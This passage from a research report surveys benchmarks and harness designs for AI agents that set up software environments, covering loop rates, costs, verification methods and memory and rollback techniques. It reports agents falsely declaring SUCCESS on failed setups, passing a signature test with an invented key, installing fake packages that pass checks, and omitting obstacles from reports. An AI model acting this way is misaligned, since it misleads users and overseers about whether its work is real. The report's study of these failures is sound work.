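| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 32 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 45 | 3 | 17 |

The agents ended 161 runs themselves, and 102 of those environments failed. The agent had declared SUCCESS in 60 of the failures and PARTIAL in 32. Only 59 of the 161 runs passed, one of them with the status PARTIAL, so at least half of the SUCCESS reports were wrong. PARTIAL reports were much more reliable, since 32 of those 33 environments failed. In 15 other runs, the agent made the opposite mistake and hit a limit after it had already produced a working environment.

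In all 32 failed runs that GPT-5.3-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro ended themselves, the agent had first run a meaningful check on the paper's code, but the check was too weak or tested the wrong part. In some runs, the two weakest models relied on much less, such as importing the library or printing a program's help text.

The checks were weak partly because of the prompt. Its instructions were to run a simple test and not the full experiments, so an agent that tried out a toy model was following them. But according to the prompt, the user would run experiments later, so an environment that lacked a package for them was still unfinished.

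DeployBench also shows why a ban on replacing dependencies can go too far. The code for SILT, a data storage system from 2011, relies on parts of a library that later versions no longer contain. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that translates the old calls into modern ones and edited eight other files, and the program then passed the check. Matter's rule against reimplementing an unavailable dependency, read strictly, would have forbidden this. The replacement was legitimate because it actually performed the functions the program needed, and running the real program was a good way to test that.

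### Obstacles left out of the report

GPT-5.4-Mini failed on SILT and left the environment unusable, but it reported the setup as PARTIAL, so the next person knew that work remained.

General improvement in a model doesn't guarantee that it will provide that information more completely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review of OpenAI's safety report on the models, notes that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

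An unreported workaround can cause the next user more trouble than the original obstacle caused the agent. Suppose a project's tests need a data file that isn't in the repository, so the agent creates an empty one and reports only that the tests pass. A developer who later gets strange results will probably look for the mistake in their own code first. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the developer might have been able to supply it in a minute, since people often have files, passwords and permissions that the agent lacks.

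The `nonebot2` run could have caused more serious trouble because its signature test passed with an invented key. Anyone who relied on the test would have believed that the software could verify real messages. In a useful report, the agent would name the missing key, say where it had looked, and list everything it had used in the key's place.

### Checking from a fresh shell or a rebuilt image

Even a designated program can depend on settings that disappear when the agent's shell closes. A fresh-shell check runs the program from a new shell that inherits nothing from the agent's session.

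The environment should be tested in a new shell that does not inherit the variables exported in the agent's terminal. Typing `bash` in that terminal is not enough, because the new shell inherits them. With Docker, running `docker exec` from outside the container starts a process without them. Inside the container, `env -i` starts a command with an empty set of variables. The new shell should also be interactive or non-interactive to match the one the next user will have.

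Starting a new container from a saved image will reveal that somebody has to restart the database after a reboot, but opening a fresh shell in the same container won't. Checking whether the agent's record of its commands is complete requires rebuilding the environment from the script or the Dockerfile, as Repo2Run does at the end of a run. DeployBench tests only the machine that the agent leaves behind, so it wouldn't detect a step missing from the agent's written instructions.

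A rebuild can also fail when the agent has done nothing wrong, for instance because a download server is down or a package has changed since the first installation. Retrying later, with the exact package versions written down, helps distinguish these cases from an incomplete script.

None of these methods reveals a fake package, because it is a file on disk like any other. Matter tested the final state of every MinimalSetupAgent run in a fresh container without network access, and the fake packages passed there too. Finding one requires checking where the packages came from. For Python, `pip freeze` shows the path of a package that `pip` installed from a local directory, which would reveal some fake packages but not one that the agent copied directly into Python's library directory.

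### Finding the step that went wrong

A check of the finished environment can show that a setup failed, but often not whether the agent misunderstood the problem or understood it and chose a bad fix. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EnConda-Bench, a benchmark that scores understanding the problem and choosing a fix separately. The researchers had language models insert mistakes, such as a wrong Python version or two steps in the wrong order, into the READMEs of 323 projects. This produced 4,201 faulty READMEs with 9,471 known errors.

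The agent has to find the errors and write a working setup script. It gets four scores:

1. For error type, the agent has to assign each error to one of six categories. The score, called F1, combines the share of real errors it finds with the share of its reports that are right.
2. For description, a language model judges whether the agent's explanation of the error matches the reference answer.
3. For the fix, the same model judges whether the proposed repair would solve the problem.
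4. For the final result, the script has to build the environment, and the project's tests have to run successfully.

Planning doesn't have a score of its own. Kuang and colleagues treat the final result as a measure of planning and action together.

| Harness and model | Error type (F1) | Description correct (%) | Fix correct (%) | Working environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single request to GPT-4.1 | 48.8 | 39.6 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
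| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.1 | 54.2 | 36.1 | 10.6 |
| Repo2Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 22.9 |

GPT-4.1 found 90.6% of the errors in a single request, but only a third of the errors it reported were real. A high detection rate can therefore mean that a model flags almost everything as an error.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents recognise errors better than they correct them, and that they have trouble turning a correct fix into a working script. They saw agents propose the right command and then leave it out of the script. But much of the last drop in the table could arise because a README contains just over two errors on average, and the agent usually has to fix all of them. If Repo2Run had an independent 47.3% chance of fixing each of two errors, it would fix both about 22% of the time, which is close to the 22.9% it achieved. For OpenHands, the same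 calculation gives 13%, compared with a measured 10.6%.

The drop in score from describing errors to fixing them is better evidence because both scores count each error separately. With the same model, the drop was 18 percentage points in OpenHands and five in Repo2Run, so how well an agent fixes the errors it has diagnosed seems to depend partly on the harness.

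## How common are these failures, and what do they cost?

Most tests of setup agents record whether the finished environment works, but not how often the agent repeated a command or lost a change. Estimates of how common these two failures are must therefore rely on success rates, counts of failed commands, and a few studies of loops in other kinds of task.

### SetupBench in 2025 and 2026

SetupBench has 93 tasks, of which 54 involve setting up software projects, 16 involve dependency conflicts, 15 involve databases and 8 involve background services. Each task comes with a one-line command that tests the result after the agent finishes, according to *Setup Bench*, the benchmark's instructions on GitHub.

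In July 2025, Arora and colleagues reported that OpenHands solved 38.9% to 57.4% of the project tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. There were only 15 database tasks, so the database range runs from three to eight successes.

They also compared the agents' actions with the best way a person could have done the task, and found 38% to 89% of the actions unnecessary. Even at 38%, an average Claude 4 Sonnet run of 47 steps would include about 18 unnecessary ones. Unnecessary actions include any exploration a skilled person would have skipped, so these figures are only an upper limit on repetition.

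Later tests on the same benchmark used other models and harnesses. The costs are averages per task.

| Published | Harness and model | Tasks | Solved (%) | Cost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenHands, GPT-4.1 | 54 projects | 46.3 | $2.20 | 29.5 |
| July 2025 | OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 54 projects | 57.4 | $10.20 | 47.1 |
| August 2026 | mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | All 93 | 59.1 | Not given | Not given |
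| November 2026 | HerAgent, GPT-4.1 | 54 projects | 48.1 to 64.8 | $0.12 | 27.5 |
| November 2026 | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 | 54 projects | 68.5 to 75.9 | $0.30 | 51.3 |

The HerAgent ranges come from three rounds over the same 54 projects. Li and colleagues' headline figure for GPT-5.4 is higher, at 90.7%, because it counts a project as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 solved 25 projects in all three rounds, 24 in one or two, and five in none.

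These results don't show a clear trend. The August 2026 test covers all 93 tasks, and no two of the three studies use the same harness. The results also vary a lot between rounds. HerAgent with GPT-4.1 solved nine more projects in its best round than in its worst, which is more than the six-project difference between the two OpenHands models.

Success rates were also lower in the first round than in later ones in most of Li and colleagues' experiments. On 420 Python projects, GPT-4o succeeded in 56.9% of first attempts and 76.7% of second attempts. That difference is too large to be chance, so something probably changed between rounds, perhaps the state of the network.

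### What the survey's percentages count

The August 2026 result comes from the survey by Bin and colleagues, who also measured how the agent worked. The agent attempted each task once, with a limit of 80 steps and one hour.

| Measure on SetupBench | Result (%) | How it is calculated | Decided by | Tasks with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed environment commands | 9.0 | Nonzero exit codes as a share of commands that manage packages, services or settings | Fixed rules | Not given |
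| Final check | 36.6 | Share of runs with a test or inspection in the last five actions or the last fifth of the run, whichever is longer | Fixed rules | 93 |
| Consequential state errors | 19.5 | Share of judged episodes in which the agent acted on wrong or forgotten information and lost time or got stuck | A language model | 50 |
| Successful recovery | 85.5 | Share of recovery attempts that fixed the failure or got the task past it | A language model | 71 |

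Bin and colleagues calculated a rate for each task and then averaged those rates for every measure except the final check. A run with two recovery attempts therefore counts as much as a run with twenty.

The 19.5% is the closest the survey comes to a count of this report's two failures. The judging model could report five kinds of error, including duplicate loops, but Bin and colleagues publish only the total, so loops could make up most of it or hardly any. The judge also reviewed only episodes that a rule had already flagged as suspicious, so the figure can't be read as the share of all runs that went wrong in this way.

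The rule detected a late check in 34 of the 93 runs, but the agent solved 55 tasks, so at least 21 successful runs ended without a detected late check. The rule does not measure how good a check was.

Another of the survey's measures seems to cover the missing `sudo`. It counts commands whose error output matches a known pattern, such as "command not found", a wrong path or a missing permission. The result on SetupBench was 0.0%, which, taken literally, would mean that agents now almost never call a program that isn't there.

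The 0.0% result is hard to believe because the survey's three other benchmarks, nearly a thousand tasks in all, also scored 0.0%, although Bin and colleagues describe runs in which the agent looked for files that didn't exist. The rule checks only standard error, so it would have found no matches if the harness merged error messages into the ordinary output. The result is therefore poor evidence that the `sudo` problem has disappeared.

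### Recovering from an error and still failing

The agent could fail 41% of its tasks despite an 85.5% recovery rate because a setup run can contain many errors, and the agent may have to get past all of them. If it had an independent 85.5% chance of recovering from each of five errors, it would get past all five only 46% of the time.

The measure also leaves out the hardest cases, because it counts only errors that the agent tried to fix. If an agent installs the wrong version and never notices, that error does not lower the rate.

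*ReTerm* (2026), a study of training for terminal agents, used a broader definition of error and found much lower recovery rates. It divides errors into five types and measures how often the agent recovers from each, using a language model as judge followed by manual checks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, even the specially trained agent recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except command misuse. The other categories include choosing a wrong strategy and failing to detect a mistake through testing, which often produce no error message.

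The two studies used different agents and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that agents cope well when a command visibly fails but badly when a mistake causes no visible failure, as is usually the case with a lost version switch.

### Loop rates outside environment setup

The best figures on loops come from DeLoop. Chen and colleagues found loops in 22.4% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's runs on web research and in 96.5% of its runs in a text-based simulation of science experiments. Each benchmark has its own rule for detecting repeats, which may account for part of the difference.

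They also found that the untrained model made an average of 16.6 unproductive duplicate calls per task on Terminal-Bench. This is probably the most relevant published number for environment setup, but it comes from a small model released in 2025, and many Terminal-Bench tasks involve no installation. A few runs with very many repeats may also have raised the average.

### Looping runs fail more often

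Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without a loop on CodeGym, the benchmark of small tools. All the runs used compressed histories.

| Model | Runs | Failed, with a loop (%) | Failed, without a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,500 | 84.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 400 | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 300 | 61.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 300 | 51.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 300 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
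| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 300 | 47.6 | 11.7 |

Every model failed more often in runs with a loop than in runs without one. The gap was widest for the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed about four times as often in runs with a loop.

With Qwen3-8B, looping runs contained 6.5 useless repeats on average, took 10.5 more steps than loop-free runs, and produced transcripts about 11,000 tokens longer. The difference in token usage is larger, because the transcript count includes each piece of text once, while a harness resends the history with every request.

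None of this proves that loops cause failure. Task difficulty could explain both, since a harder task gives an agent more reasons to fail and takes more steps, which leaves more chances to repeat one. The step counts fit this explanation, because looping runs are 10.5 steps longer than the others and repeats account for only 6.5 of those steps.

Such comparisons can be misleading. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 trajectories by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who found, like many researchers before them, that longer runs failed more often overall. But the relationship reversed once they accounted for task difficulty. An agent may run longer on a hard task because the task requires more work.

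*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found similar error rates in successful and failed runs when Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated business software through terminal commands. A small cluster of failed runs made more than 30 tool calls each, which the paper attributes to occasional unproductive loops, but it gives task difficulty as the main reason for failure.

In HerAgent, failed runs had more repairs than successful runs on some benchmarks but not on others. On one set of Python projects, failed runs averaged 7.2 repairs, compared with 2.1 for successful runs. The difference was small on SetupBench, at 1.9 compared with 1.4, and there was no difference on a third benchmark.

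An experiment that reduces loops gives better evidence of their effect. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, which cut its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%. If loops alone explained the gap in success between runs with and without them, the model's success rate should have risen from 25.1% to about 31%, but it rose only to 25.9%.

With Qwen3-14B, the same approach reduced the loop rate from 42.9% to 12.3% and raised the success rate from 45.1% to 52.3%, a slightly larger gain than this calculation predicts. Loops may well cause some of the larger model's failures, but they look more like a symptom in the smaller model. Training can also change other behaviour, so neither result isolates the effect of loops.

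### What an attempt costs

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) measures the resources that setup agents use. The benchmark contains 334 reported problems from 40 projects in nine programming languages. For each problem, the agent must write a Dockerfile and a test that fails on the faulty code and passes once the correct fix is applied.

With SWE-Builder, a harness in which four specialised agents work together, ten models succeeded on 17% to 38% of the problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at 37.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 35.5%. These models are now old, but their results show that token use and success are only loosely related. Kimi-K2-0905 used about 121,000 tokens per problem and succeeded on 37.6%, while GPT-5-Mini used about 443,000 and succeeded on 34.1%.

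A full run took between 24 and 44 hours, depending on the model, and the finished images averaged about one gigabyte. The RepoLaunch harness, in which a single agent issues Bash commands one after another, needed three times as many input tokens as SWE-Builder because its command history kept growing. It succeeded on only 8.9% of problems, compared with an average of 30.6% for SWE-Builder.

About a fifth of the problems came from projects that a standard command such as `pip install -r requirements.txt` could set up, and SWE-Builder solved only 39.1% of these problems. Part of the difficulty was writing the test, which is a separate skill from setting up the environment.

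Fu and colleagues sorted SWE-Builder's failures by type. The Docker image failed to build in 36.1% of all attempts, and the agent produced no usable test in 18.1%. Neither kind of failure led to a submission, so neither could be mistaken for a finished environment. In another 12.7% of attempts, the agent submitted a test that wrongly passed on the faulty code.

In SWE-Builder, 2.6% of attempts ended with the agent submitting an environment that lacked something the test needed. That is about one in 17 of the attempts that ended in a submission, and it is one of the few direct counts of unfinished environments. The rate is much lower than the share of false SUCCESS reports on DeployBench, probably because SWE-Builder runs the test itself and sends the agents back to work if it fails.

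### Results from newer models

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, September 2026) tested seven more recent models on 136 deployment tasks. These go beyond setup because the agent has to write or repair the files that start a complete application, often with several containers that must connect to each other. All seven models used the same harness, which keeps one shell open, and most tasks had a limit of 40 tool calls.

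| Model | Solved (%) | Median tool calls | Runs stopped by a step or time limit | Of these, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 75.0 | 35 | 42 | 27 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 72.8 | 29 | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.9 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.9 | 35 | 53 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2 | 30 | 44 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.2 | 11 | 0 | |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 52.9 | 37.5 | 61 | 22 |

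GPT-5.6-Terra solved 95 tasks and Claude-Sonnet-5 solved 99, but Claude-Sonnet-5 typically made three times as many calls. The extra calls may have been careful checks, exploration or useless repeats, and Ding and colleagues do not separate them. More than half of the runs that hit a limit had already produced a working deployment, so hitting a limit did not always mean the agent was stuck.

When the agent has finished, the grader keeps only the agent's configuration files, deletes everything else and rebuilds the application from those files. The agent therefore gets no credit for a service it started by hand or a setting it changed in a running container. The task description warns the agent about this.

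Success rates of 53% to 75% under these conditions suggest that recent models can often write down everything an environment needs. But the results do not show how many of the 313 failures came from a change that the agent made and didn't record, because Ding and colleagues classify failures by the stage at which the rebuilt application broke. In the largest group, 110 failures, the application built correctly but did not start up and stay running. Either an unrecorded change or an ordinary configuration mistake could cause this.

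In a small trial in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, with no step limit, solved 11 of 12 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra or other models from the last months of 2026, so there is no measured rate of loops or lost changes in setup work for the strongest current models.

### What nobody has counted

Li and colleagues sorted 904 failed HerAgent runs by cause. Missing dependencies accounted for 45.6% and conflicting dependencies for 17.5%. None of the seven categories is specific to repeated commands or lost changes, although some cases could be counted under other causes. For example, the 12.5% of failures with faulty scripts include scripts that ran in the wrong directory.

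Li and colleagues measured a related loss by stopping HerAgent from adding its repairs to the setup script. Of the 54 SetupBench projects, 36 passed the agent's own checks in the container, but only 20 passed when the script ran in a clean one. Nearly half of the environments that seemed finished therefore depended on repairs missing from the script. When HerAgent did add its repairs, all 52 projects that passed in the container also passed in a clean one. Because the researchers disabled this safeguard deliberately, the experiment gives little evidence of how often an agent fails to record a repair when it is supposed to.

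No study here reports how often an agent tries `sudo` again after learning that it isn't installed. The nearest figures are the retry rates that Singh and colleagues measured in altered terminal tasks, but those cover failed approaches of every kind. Repeated `sudo` attempts would be fairly easy to count in existing trajectories. A program could search for "sudo: command not found" and check whether a later command uses `sudo` before anything has installed it. A meaningful rate would include only runs on machines without `sudo`.

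How often version switches are lost is also unknown, and the count of EnvPilot's failures does not separate these losses from other version problems. Existing trajectories are less useful here because a switch that will be lost looks the same as one that will last. Measuring the frequency would require rerunning the agents and starting a new process after every switch to see which version it gets.

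## Which changes to the harness help?

Changing a harness is usually quicker than training a model, and it works even with models that only their developers can retrain. But most tests of these changes compare only success rates, which can also rise because of a better model or extra attempts.

### Adding a warning or a few facts to the prompt

The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt. EnvPilot's prompt, for example, includes a warning that a failed command will fail again unless the agent modifies it. The developers didn't compare EnvPilot with and without this warning, so the warning's effect is unknown.

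The warning would hardly have helped in the nginx task, where the plain model changed its command but kept the useless `sudo`. It is also wrong for a download that failed because of a network fault. An instruction to name the cause of the error and say how the next command avoids it would fit both cases better, but it is also untested.

A harness can also state some facts about the machine. Before the model's first step, it could run `id -u`, `command -v sudo` and `pyenv versions`, and add a few lines to the prompt:

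- The user is root, and `sudo` is not installed.
- Python 3.8.18 is active, and 3.12.4 is also installed.
- Every command runs in a new shell.

With these lines, the agent would have no reason to try `sudo`. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who altered terminal tasks and found that models could usually solve them once the instructions described what had changed. A general list of facts would probably help less, because each of those descriptions pointed to the obstacle in its task. Such a list also goes out of date. For example, after the agent runs `pyenv global 3.12.4`, the line about Python is false unless the harness checks again.

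### Blocking repeats and asking for reflection

A stricter remedy is to refuse a call the agent has already made and return the earlier result instead. Chen and colleagues tested this in the DeLoop study. They also tested Reflexion, a 2023 method by Shinn and colleagues in which the model writes down what went wrong and reads the note before continuing. In the DeLoop study, the model wrote these notes only when it was stuck.

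The table shows both, along with several ways of managing the history. All rows are for Qwen3-8B on the same 300 CodeGym tasks.

| Harness | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Summaries, with reflection when stuck | 55.3 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Summaries, with the blocker | 46.7 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| LLMLingua-2, a compression tool | 46.7 | 23.7 | 14.5 |
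| ACON, another compression tool | 46.3 | 29.3 | 14.8 |
| Older steps in a memory that the harness searches | 42.7 | 27.7 | 13.3 |
| Full history | 29.0 | 31.7 | 12.2 |

The first and last rows average three runs, and the others come from one run each. The two-point drop with reflection could easily be chance. The blocker's effect on loops is too large to be chance, but the blocker had practically no effect on success.

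The blocker did not reduce how often the model tried to repeat calls it had already executed. The model proposed such a call in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker and 69.8% without it. Each proposal the blocker refuses still uses up one of the model's turns. In environment setup, a blocker could at least save the ten minutes that a failed installation would take to fail again, but the agent would still have to find a better command.

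A blocker that ignores changes to the machine can also do harm. If the agent corrected a configuration file and reran the same check, the blocker would return the old error, and the agent would look for a mistake it had already fixed. A harness could avoid this by clearing the list of blocked commands whenever a command may have changed the machine.

Keeping the full history worked better than any of the other changes. If the model still has room in its input, delaying compression is therefore worth trying before adding a blocker. But setup logs are much longer than CodeGym's results, so an agent in a terminal will reach the input limit sooner.

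### Offering the model other actions

CANDID, the system for desktop agents, is based on the observation that a small model stuck in a loop can often produce a better action if the harness asks it several times. Once the harness has found a likely loop and the model has confirmed it, the procedure by Lee and Choi continues like this:

1. The harness asks the model for four more actions from the same state, with more randomness than usual.
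2. It removes malformed actions, actions that would continue the loop, and any claim that the task is finished. It also merges duplicates.
3. If one action remains, the harness carries it out. If several remain, the model chooses among them, and if none do, the original action goes ahead.

The harness runs only the chosen action, so the other candidates use tokens but can't damage anything. When agents were repeating themselves, all four candidates differed from one another in 47.7% of cases and were all the same in 8.4%.

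On the OSWorld desktop tasks, CANDID raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 35.3% to 38.8%, averaged over five runs, and took about 10% more time. Written feedback about the loop raised the rate to only 37.0%, and the model repeated exactly the same action after 61.5% of these messages. The timing of the extra candidates also mattered, since success fell to 23.5% when the harness sampled several actions at every step.

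Part of CANDID's gain comes from a second rule, meant to keep agents from stopping too early. When the agent declares the task finished, the harness samples four more actions and accepts the declaration only if all the valid ones also declare it finished. Lee and Choi used this rule alone with another model, OpenCUA-7B. With a limit of 100 steps, false claims of success fell from about 241 to 172 in 361 tasks, and the success rate rose from 26.1% to 30.6%. However, more runs reached the step limit. Agreement is also weak evidence that an environment is finished, because a model that consistently overlooks a missing package will declare the task finished in every sample.

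CANDID would need a different filter for terminals. In the `sudo` case, the candidates might include both `sudo apt-get install nginx` and `apt install nginx`. A filter that compares text would keep both, so the model would still have to choose the one without `sudo`.

### Lessons from earlier projects

The remedies so far treat each project as if it were the agent's first. EnvPilot instead provides the agent with lessons from earlier setups. To create them, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DeLoop, collected 781 trajectories of successful and failed setup runs. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 condense these into 667 entries, each with three parts:

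- **Problem:** the library `libgcc_s.so.1` is missing, so Rust's build tool, `cargo`, fails.
- **Solution:** install the package that provides this library.
- **Action:** `apk add libgcc`

This entry also shows why an agent needs an explanation as well as a command. The command uses `apk`, the package manager of Alpine Linux, but EnvPilot's test containers run Ubuntu, so an agent there would have to work out the equivalent `apt` command from the explanation.

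EnvPilot looks for relevant lessons before the agent runs its first command:

1. A language model reads the project's documentation and configuration files, and writes a profile of its language versions, package managers, and build and test commands.
2. From this profile, the model writes several questions about problems that may arise, such as how to make PyTorch 1.8 work with Python 3.9.
3. For each question, the harness ranks the entries by how similar their problems are to it in meaning.
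4. The harness combines the rankings and gives the agent the ten best entries together with the profile.

Each entry e receives a score based on its rank for every question i:

Score(e) = Σᵢ 1 / (rankᵢ(e) + 60)

A lesson that ranks first for one question and third for another scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A lesson that appears in only one ranking can score at most 1/61, about 0.016, so lessons that apply to several likely problems tend to come out higher.

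Chen and colleagues compared EnvPilot with other harnesses on 112 projects, none of which had contributed to the memory. A project counted as set up if its tests ran to the end, whether or not they passed. A language model checked this, and its results matched those of human reviewers on 98% of 460 runs.

| Harness | Set up with GPT-4o-mini (%) | Set up with DeepSeek-V3-0324 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 23.2 | 43.8 |
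| RepoLaunch | 40.2 | 55.4 |
| SWE-agent, adapted for setup | 24.1 | 62.5 |
| EnvPilot | 46.4 | 75.0 |

The comparison with SWE-agent is the most informative because EnvPilot is the same harness with the memory added. In three runs of each version with DeepSeek-V3-0324, the memory raised the average from 62.2% to 74.1%, and the worst run with it beat the best run without it. The memory added half a cent to the cost of each project.

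It is less clear how much the memory reduced repetition. On difficult builds, such as the database Dragonfly, agents without the memory often wasted five to ten steps on retries, while EnvPilot quickly found the cause and changed its approach. But there is no figure for how often agents got stuck in loops across the whole test, and the average number of model calls fell only from 30 to 28.

The researchers also tested four reduced versions of the memory. One searched with the project's own documentation instead of the generated questions, one stored the lessons as plain text, one left out the solution, and one left out the action. Each set up 75 projects. The complete version set up 84, 78 and 87 in its three runs. Its worst run was only three projects better than the reduced versions, so the results are fairly weak evidence that every part is necessary.

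The success rate rose from 68.8% with five memory entries to 75.0% with ten, then fell to 71.4% with 20. On the 25 C and C++ projects, the agent succeeded 17 times without the memory and 15 times with it. Such a small difference may be chance, but Chen and colleagues suggest that advice is easier to misapply in these languages because their build tools vary so much. They also found that EnvPilot's elaborate preparations caused new problems on a few simple projects where a direct `pip install` was enough. The memory also did not prevent the activation failure on Nuxt.

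### A memory that records its own results

SetupX searches its experience store during the run, after an error has occurred. *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes entries that contain error patterns, advice, commands and a count of how often the entry has helped. One entry, for a version conflict in the Python tool Poetry, advises the agent to solve the conflict within Poetry rather than fall back on `pip`. The agent had received this advice 63 times, with 37 successes, 15 failures and 11 unclear results.

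The harness ranks entries by this formula:

score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × bonus

For an entry used at least five times, the bonus is 1.5 if its success rate is 20% or more and 0.6 if the rate is below 10%. In all other cases, the bonus is 1. With a similarity of 0.8, the Poetry entry scores 0.8 × 1.59 × 1.5, or about 1.9. A new entry with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.9, even though it matches the error better. To allow for such cases, a language model then reads the ten highest-scoring entries and selects up to three.

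On 100 Python projects from EnvBench, SetupX succeeded on 92 with the store and 82 without it. Claude Code succeeded on 73 and ExecutionAgent on 59. All three systems used the model Qwen3.5-Plus. The store contained no entries from the tested projects. With one run per project, the gain of ten projects is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

The quality of the store seems to matter a lot. When Zhou and colleagues added misleading entries and left out the final selection by a language model, SetupX set up 81 projects, one fewer than without any store. When they kept the selection, it set up 88 despite the misleading entries.

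The comparison with other agents should be read with some caution because SetupX's own Prosecutor and Judge made the final judgment, and its setup agent consults a verifier that looks for similar faults during the run. Matter found that SetupX can count an environment with an invented package as a success, so 92% may overstate how many environments were sound.

### Keeping a setting for the next command

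To keep variables from being lost, SetupX also lets the agent use an action called SET_ENV instead of running `export`. The harness then applies the variable to every later command. In the earlier `pyenv` example, setting `PYENV_VERSION` to 3.12.4 this way would have made the switch last, even with a new shell for every command.

HerAgent stores such settings in a part of its setup script called the prelude. Li and colleagues use it for settings such as the working directory, `PATH` and the location of a virtual environment. Because the prelude is part of the script, anyone who rebuilds the environment from the script also gets these settings. Neither study measures the effect of this feature on its own.

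An environment variable that works for the agent may be missing for the next user. Zhou and colleagues compared SetupX with the coding agent Qwen Code on 22 groups of projects that have to work together. In one group, Qwen Code installed the client for the database TerminusDB in a virtual environment and started the database server. But it didn't add the environment to the container's default `PATH`, so a new user who typed `python` or `pytest` got an error. SetupX's container did not have this problem. SetupX had also run the tests that connect the client to the server, while Qwen Code had only listed its tests.

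### Rolling back a failed command

According to Matter's description, Repo2Run's harness takes a snapshot of the container before any command that may change it. If the command returns a nonzero exit code, the harness restores the snapshot, except after certain commands that only inspect the system.

This helps when a command does some damage before it fails. In the following invented example, a project uses NumPy 1.26 and a version of pandas that does not work with NumPy 2.

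| Step | Command | Without rollback | With rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pip install --upgrade numpy && pip install oldlib==1.0` | Installs NumPy 2, then fails because `oldlib` 1.0 is no longer available | The same failure, but the harness restores NumPy 1.26 |
| 2 | `pip install oldlib==1.1` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 3 | `python -c "import pandas"` | Crashes because pandas does not fit NumPy 2 | Succeeds |

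Without rollback, the error appears two steps after its cause, and its message concerns pandas, which the agent never touched.

The same rule can also discard useful work. Suppose another project takes 25 minutes to compile, and its documentation requires a program called `doxygen`.

| Step | Command | Without rollback | With rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `make && make docs` | Compiles the program, then fails because `doxygen` is missing | The same failure, and the harness deletes the compiled files |
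| 2 | `apt install -y doxygen` | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 3 | `make && make docs` | Reuses the compiled files and finishes in seconds | Compiles everything again for 25 minutes |

The harness cannot tell the two cases apart from the exit code. The agent could have kept its progress by running `make` and `make docs` as separate commands, since the harness would then have undone only the second. Rollback also does not undo a harmful command that succeeds, such as the one that installed Node.js 17 in the DataHub run.

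Restoring a snapshot can itself undo some of the agent's setup, because the harness starts a new container from the snapshot. This stops running databases and clears exported variables, and the agent has to set them up again unless the harness does it automatically.

Rollback also does not stop an agent from repeating failed commands, because it returns the machine to the state in which the model chose the failed command. Zhou and colleagues describe a Repo2Run attempt to set up FHEMPY, a Python extension for smart-home software, in which `poetry install` failed because of a version conflict. The agent repeated similar commands, then switched to `pip install`, which installed the wrong versions and caused further errors.

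Once the project's tests load, Repo2Run converts the commands it has kept into a Dockerfile and rebuilds the environment from it. Rollback makes the Dockerfile more reliable because it removes changes left by failed commands, which the Dockerfile would not reproduce.

Repo2Run built 86.0% of 420 Python projects with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues cite a success rate of 22.1% for a single attempt without repairs, and an improvement of 3.1% from rollback. Most of the difference between 22.1% and 86.0% therefore seems to come from letting the agent see errors and try again.

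### Going back further than the last command

A command often fails because of a mistake made much earlier, so undoing only that command doesn't fix the cause. SetupX therefore lets the agent choose how far to go back. The harness adds a snapshot to a stack before it tries a suggestion from its experience store. It then runs the suggested commands, compares the errors before and after, and restores the snapshot if the attempt fails. The agent can later go back several snapshots at once if it decides that a whole series of changes was a mistake.

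In the published description, only this action adds snapshots, so the agent can't return to every earlier command. Removing the experience store therefore probably removes most of the snapshots too, and the difference between 82 and 92 projects may include some benefit from rollback.

HerAgent divides the setup into blocks, such as installing system packages, providing the programming language or installing the project's dependencies. Each block has its own commands and a test. The harness handles them like this:

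1. It runs a block and its test, and saves a snapshot if both succeed.
2. If the block fails, the agent looks for a repair and writes it into the block's script. The harness then runs the repaired script from the previous snapshot.
3. If no repair works, the agent judges which earlier block caused the problem. The harness returns to the snapshot before that block and continues from there.
4. When all the blocks work, the harness runs the whole script in a clean container.

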